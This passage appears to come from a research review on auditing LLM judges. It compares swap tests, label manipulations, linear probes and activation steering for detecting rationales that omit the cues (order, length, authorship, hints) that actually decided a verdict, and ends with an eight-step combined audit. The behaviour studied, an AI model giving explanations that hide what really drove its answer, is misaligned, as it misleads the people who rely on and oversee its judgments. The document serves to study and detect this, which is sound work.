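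The objection is strong when a judge passes the test, because the judge might ignore the one label that the researcher varied and still misdescribe how it weighed the answers. It is weak when the judge fails. If an "expert" label reverses the verdict and the rationale doesn't mention the label, the rationale omits a deciding factor, whatever happened inside the model.

Counting how often explanations mention an influential cue can still mislead. Siegel and colleagues studied a test that inserts a word into the input and, if the prediction changes, checks whether the explanation mentions the word. A model that copied its whole input into every explanation would get a perfect score. They therefore measured the correlation between how far the inserted word shifted the model's probabilities and whether the explanation mentioned it. The size of the shift is

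½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where P and Q are the probabilities of each answer x before and after the change.

The two measures ranked Llama-2-70B's explanations on two tasks in opposite order. When an inserted word changed the model's prediction, its explanations omitted the word 24.1% of the time on common-sense questions and 29.3% of the time on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, which makes the common-sense explanations slightly better by omission rate. They were worse by the correlation between a word's effect and its mention, which was 0.08 compared with 0.41 on the sentence task, because they tended to repeat the inserted word whether or not it had affected the prediction. A judge that mentioned the "expert" label in every rationale would likewise have a low omission rate, but its rationales would not show when the label had affected the verdict.

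When swapping the answers reverses the verdict, the judge's probabilities can also show which of the two verdicts was due to order, which the winners alone cannot show. If the judge favors whichever answer comes first by the same amount in both runs, averaging the margins cancels that bias and shows which answer would have won on content. However, a judge that reasons before answering may put almost all of its probability on one verdict, which makes the probabilities uninformative. In that case, it is more practical to run each order several times and count the verdicts.

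A judge can pass the swap test while consistently favoring length or style, which is the test's main weakness. To test the effect of style, Tapwal and colleagues made one of two summaries more assertive without changing its facts, and 4 to 11% of verdicts moved toward it under the ordinary prompt. But a more assertive summary may also be clearer, which a judge could fairly reward. Each such test also covers only the cue that researchers chose to vary. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) similarly points out that a model that usually admits to using hints may still leave other important factors out of its explanation.

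### What activations can add

Researchers can use internal methods to examine a verdict without changing the answers. To test for length bias, they can remove a length direction from the judge's activations instead of having someone shorten an answer, which might also change its quality. Self-preference is even harder to test through the input when writing style is the only clue to authorship, because there is no label to delete and rewriting the answer also makes it less familiar to the judge. Removing an authorship direction would avoid the rewriting, but nobody has yet shown that this direction affects preferences.

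Activations can also help flag a suspect verdict from a single run. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this on models answering multiple-choice questions with misleading hints. They ran each training question with and without the hint, and labeled the model as influenced if the probability of the hinted answer changed by more than a set amount. They then trained a linear probe to predict this label from the activation at the end of the hint. On new questions, the probe needed only the run with the hint. Another model checked whether the written reasoning mentioned relying on the hint.

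The probe detected the hint's influence in 37.8% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 38.9% of Gemma-2-9B's. The reasoning mentioned that influence in only 28.6% and 23.1% of those cases. The probes are more reliable for these averages than for individual responses. Across the study's models and tasks, they classified 83 to 91% of new examples correctly. For Qwen3-8B, the probe detected influence in only 13.8% of responses, so errors at that rate could account for many of the detections. A detection is a good reason to rerun the question without the hint, but it isn't enough to call the reasoning unfaithful.

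Internal measures are not automatically more trustworthy than behavioral ones. Siegel and colleagues cite Contrast Consistent Search, a method that reads activations to detect when a model gives an answer it represents as false. Later work found that the method often picks up unrelated features. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* recommends checking explanations against activations but warns that edits can change more of the meaning than intended, because transformers spread their computations over many components.

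Probes may also fail on new data. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained probes for human preferences on seven of their eight benchmarks at a time and tested them on the eighth. These probes beat the judge's own verdict on only one benchmark. Shaik and colleagues had more success moving their flip probes from JudgeBench to MT-Bench, perhaps because signs of a close call vary less between benchmarks than signs of a good answer.

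*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared behavioral measures and linear probes against human labels of faithfulness for 1,303 reasoning texts by four models. Some of the behavioral measures separated faithful from unfaithful reasoning when the answer was correct, with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.67, but none was clearly better than chance when the answer was wrong. Linear probes worked on wrong answers in Llama-3.1-8B but on correct answers in Qwen2.5-7B, and the researchers found no direction shared between correct and wrong answers.

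One behavioral measure did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.35. It removes steps from the reasoning and counts a large change in the answer's probability as a sign of faithfulness. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer without the missing step. GPT-4o-mini, which simply read the reasoning, did better than every behavioral measure, with AUROCs of 0.83 on correct answers and 0.68 on wrong ones.

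These results do not settle which approach is better, because the annotators could not observe what had produced each answer. A method could match their labels perfectly and still miss an influence that left no trace in the text. Still, the difference between correct and wrong answers suggests that a check on a judge may work when the judge agrees with human raters but fail when it disagrees with them.

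### Internal checks depend on behavioral tests

Several of the probes and directions in these studies come from behavioral tests. Shaik and colleagues labeled every training pair by swapping the answers. A perfect flip probe would reproduce the swap test's result, so it could not reveal any position effect that the test had missed.

Errors in the behavioral test, such as random changes in the verdict, carry over to the probe. As a control, Shaik and colleagues repeated 100 pairs in the same order. This changed no verdicts, while swapping the order changed 19 to 47, depending on the judge. But the judges always chose the most likely next token, so identical prompts were expected to give identical verdicts.

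Xu and colleagues likewise fitted their bias directions only to pairs where a cue had changed the scores, reasoning that the other pairs had no scoring failure to explain. This makes sense for studying scores, but it leaves out cases where a label changes the rationale but not the score. Hong and colleagues' hint probe depends on behavior in the same way.

Researchers can train a probe without behavioral labels, but they then need other evidence that the information it finds affects the output. In another experiment, Hong and colleagues asked questions such as "Who is the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse?" They trained a probe on simpler one-step questions, then used it to look for the intermediate answer, Justin Bieber. Finding his name shows that it can be decoded from the activations, but the model could have recalled the mother's name without using it. Similarly, Mukherjee and Sitaram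 trained their length probe on length itself, so its direction became evidence about verdicts only when they edited it and the verdicts changed.

A probe may still improve on the swap test used to train it. The result of one swap on a nearly tied pair is partly chance, but a probe trained on hundreds of swaps can average out some of that noise. A probe might also work where no clean behavioral test exists. For example, a researcher could train it on answers with author labels and apply it to answers whose style alone reveals the author. The researcher would not know whether it works there until someone checked it on cases where the cause of the verdict was known.

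Angdembay and colleagues provide some evidence that probes can extend behavioral tests to new cases. They trained probes on cases where a hint changed the model's answer but the model's reasoning did not mention the hint. These probes also detected some of the reasoning that people had labeled unfaithful, though success depended on the model and the source of the questions. Probes trained on staged examples, in which the researchers told models to answer first and then justify the answer, did not transfer. Tests that change a model's answer may therefore provide better training data than staged examples. Probes used this way do not replace behavioral tests.

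### What a flip probe could save

The clearest practical use of a flip probe is to reduce the number of repeated judgments. Shaik and colleagues did not test this use, so the following calculation is only illustrative. It assumes 1,000 pairs, 373 of which would flip, and a probe with an AUROC of 0.85. These figures match the results for Qwen3-8B on JudgeBench.

Suppose that the probe's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 for stable pairs and mean d for flipped pairs, both with a standard deviation of 1. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), so an AUROC of 0.85 gives d ≈ 1.47. To rerun the riskier half of the pairs, the researcher needs a cutoff t that satisfies

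0.373 Φ(d − t) + 0.627 Φ(−t) = 0.5

The solution is t ≈ 0.51. About 83% of the flipped pairs (roughly 310 of the 373) score above it. The researcher needs 1,000 first judgments and 500 repeats.

The table compares this with other policies. The baseline is the combined predictor that Shaik and colleagues compared with their probe. It doesn't use the residual stream, and it had an AUROC of 0.776 for the same judge. Flip counts are rounded to the nearest ten, except for the full swap test.

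| Policy | Judgments | Flips found |
|---|---|---|
| Swap every pair | 2,000 | 373 |
| Rerun a random half | 1,500 | 190 |
| Rerun the riskier half according to the baseline | 1,500 | 280 |
| Rerun the riskier half according to the probe | 1,500 | 310 |

Reading activations finds only about 30 more flips than the baseline. A commercial judge that reports token probabilities could therefore provide most of the benefit. The probe is also much less useful for some judges. For Llama-3.1-8B, with a flip rate of 40.3% and an AUROC of 0.621, the probe would find about 240 of 403 flips by the same calculation, while testing a random half would find about 200.

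Training the probe reduces the savings further. Shaik and colleagues used 534 pairs, each judged in both orders. If these pairs came from the 1,000 in the example, only 466 would remain for the probe to sort. The researcher would need about 1,770 judgments in total and would find about 340 flips. If the training pairs came from elsewhere, the probe would have to sort about 2,100 new pairs to save the 1,068 judgments used in training. The calculation leaves out the computing time needed to store and read activations.

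A researcher who needs order-averaged verdicts for every pair saves no runs with an internal check, because each pair must run in both orders anyway. Mukherjee and Sitaram's preference probes also need both orders, so they take as many runs as averaging. Selective reruns are more useful for finding doubtful verdicts. In experiments by Shaik and colleagues, the initial verdict was correct on 60 to 69% of stable pairs, compared with 47 to 51% of pairs whose verdict flipped.

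### The cases side by side

The next table lists the main cases by the strongest claim each supports. For behavioral tests, "changes the verdict" means that changing the prompt changed the verdict. The other levels of claim come from Mukherjee and Sitaram. The last three studies are about question answering.

| Cue or factor | Study | Tool | Level of claim | Written rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
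| Order | Zheng and colleagues | Swap test | Changes the verdict | Yes |
| Date and source labels | Marioriyad and colleagues | Swapped labels | Changes the verdict | Yes, after the verdict |
| Labels on summaries | Tapwal and colleagues | Changed or removed labels | Changes the verdict | Yes |
| Order | Shaik and colleagues | Linear probe | Decodable | Brief reasoning, not analyzed |
| Order | Mukherjee and Sitaram | Removal of attention heads | Causally influential | No |
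| Length | Mukherjee and Sitaram | Removal of a direction | Causally influential | No |
| Authorship, popularity and other labels | Xu and colleagues | Steering | Causally influential | No |
| Own authorship | Ackerman and Panickssery | Steering and removal | Causally influential for claims of authorship | No |
| Self-preference | Barzdukas and colleagues | Steering | Causally influential | No |
| Answer format | Feldhus and colleagues | Patching | Causally influential | No |
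| Early answer | Cox and colleagues | Probe and steering | Causally influential | Yes |
| Unmentioned hint | Mirtaheri and Belkin | Nonlinear probe | Decodable | Yes |
| Misleading hint | Hong and colleagues | Linear probe | Decodable | Yes |

Only the behavioral studies of judges examine rationales, so they provide nearly all the direct evidence that judges omit factors that influenced their verdicts. The internal studies add evidence about how cues could produce those verdicts.

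### A combined audit

A researcher can combine the two approaches for a judge that compares two answers and writes a rationale before its verdict. The first four steps also work on commercial judges, but the rest require the model's weights unless the researcher uses a text classifier.

1. Choose the cues to test, and decide in advance which of them a fair judge may use. An expert's name could be legitimate evidence about a medical answer, but order never is. Save every rationale, along with the verdict probabilities if the judge provides them.

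2. Run some identical prompts several times to measure how often verdicts change by chance. Then swap the answers in a random sample of pairs, and run other pairs with and without each label. For length and style, write new versions of the answers and have people check that their quality is unchanged. Compare majority verdicts over several runs.

3. Look for biases that a swap test would miss. Check how well length alone predicts the judge's verdicts, and whether people choose the longer answer as often on the same pairs. A large difference is a reason to test length more carefully, even if the judge never changes its verdict after a swap.

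4. Decide whether each rationale names the cue as a reason for the verdict. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work by Young in which three automated methods classified the same 10,276 cases and gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On one type of hint, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than chance. At least two people should therefore code a sample independently. Compare how often rationales name the cue when it changed the verdict and when it did not.

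5. Train a probe on the results of the second step, keeping all versions of a question on the same side of the split. Test it on new questions and on labels with new wording. Compare it with a classifier that reads the full prompt and rationale, and with simple features such as length and verdict probabilities. If the probe does no better, use the simpler method.

6. Use the best predictor to choose which of the remaining pairs to run again, and add a random sample of the pairs it considers safe. In the illustration, the 500 pairs left out contain about 63 flips. Rerunning 100 of them at random would reveal about 13, enough to estimate the total with a standard error of about 15.

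7. Test internal edits first on a cue that the researcher can also delete. Removing the "expert" direction from the activations should reverse roughly the same verdicts as deleting the label from the prompt, and should leave verdicts on unlabeled pairs alone. Edits along random directions, directions for other cues and directions fitted to scrambled labels should not have this effect. If the method passes, apply it to cues such as writing style, with the same controls, and treat the results as less certain.

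8. Call a rationale unfaithful if a cue changed that verdict and the rationale leaves it out. When a swap reverses the winner, this applies to at least one of the two rationales, and the average margin may show which. If only a probe has raised a concern, call the rationale suspect until another test confirms it. For the others, list the cues they passed instead of calling them faithful, and report verdicts that agree with human raters separately from those that do not.
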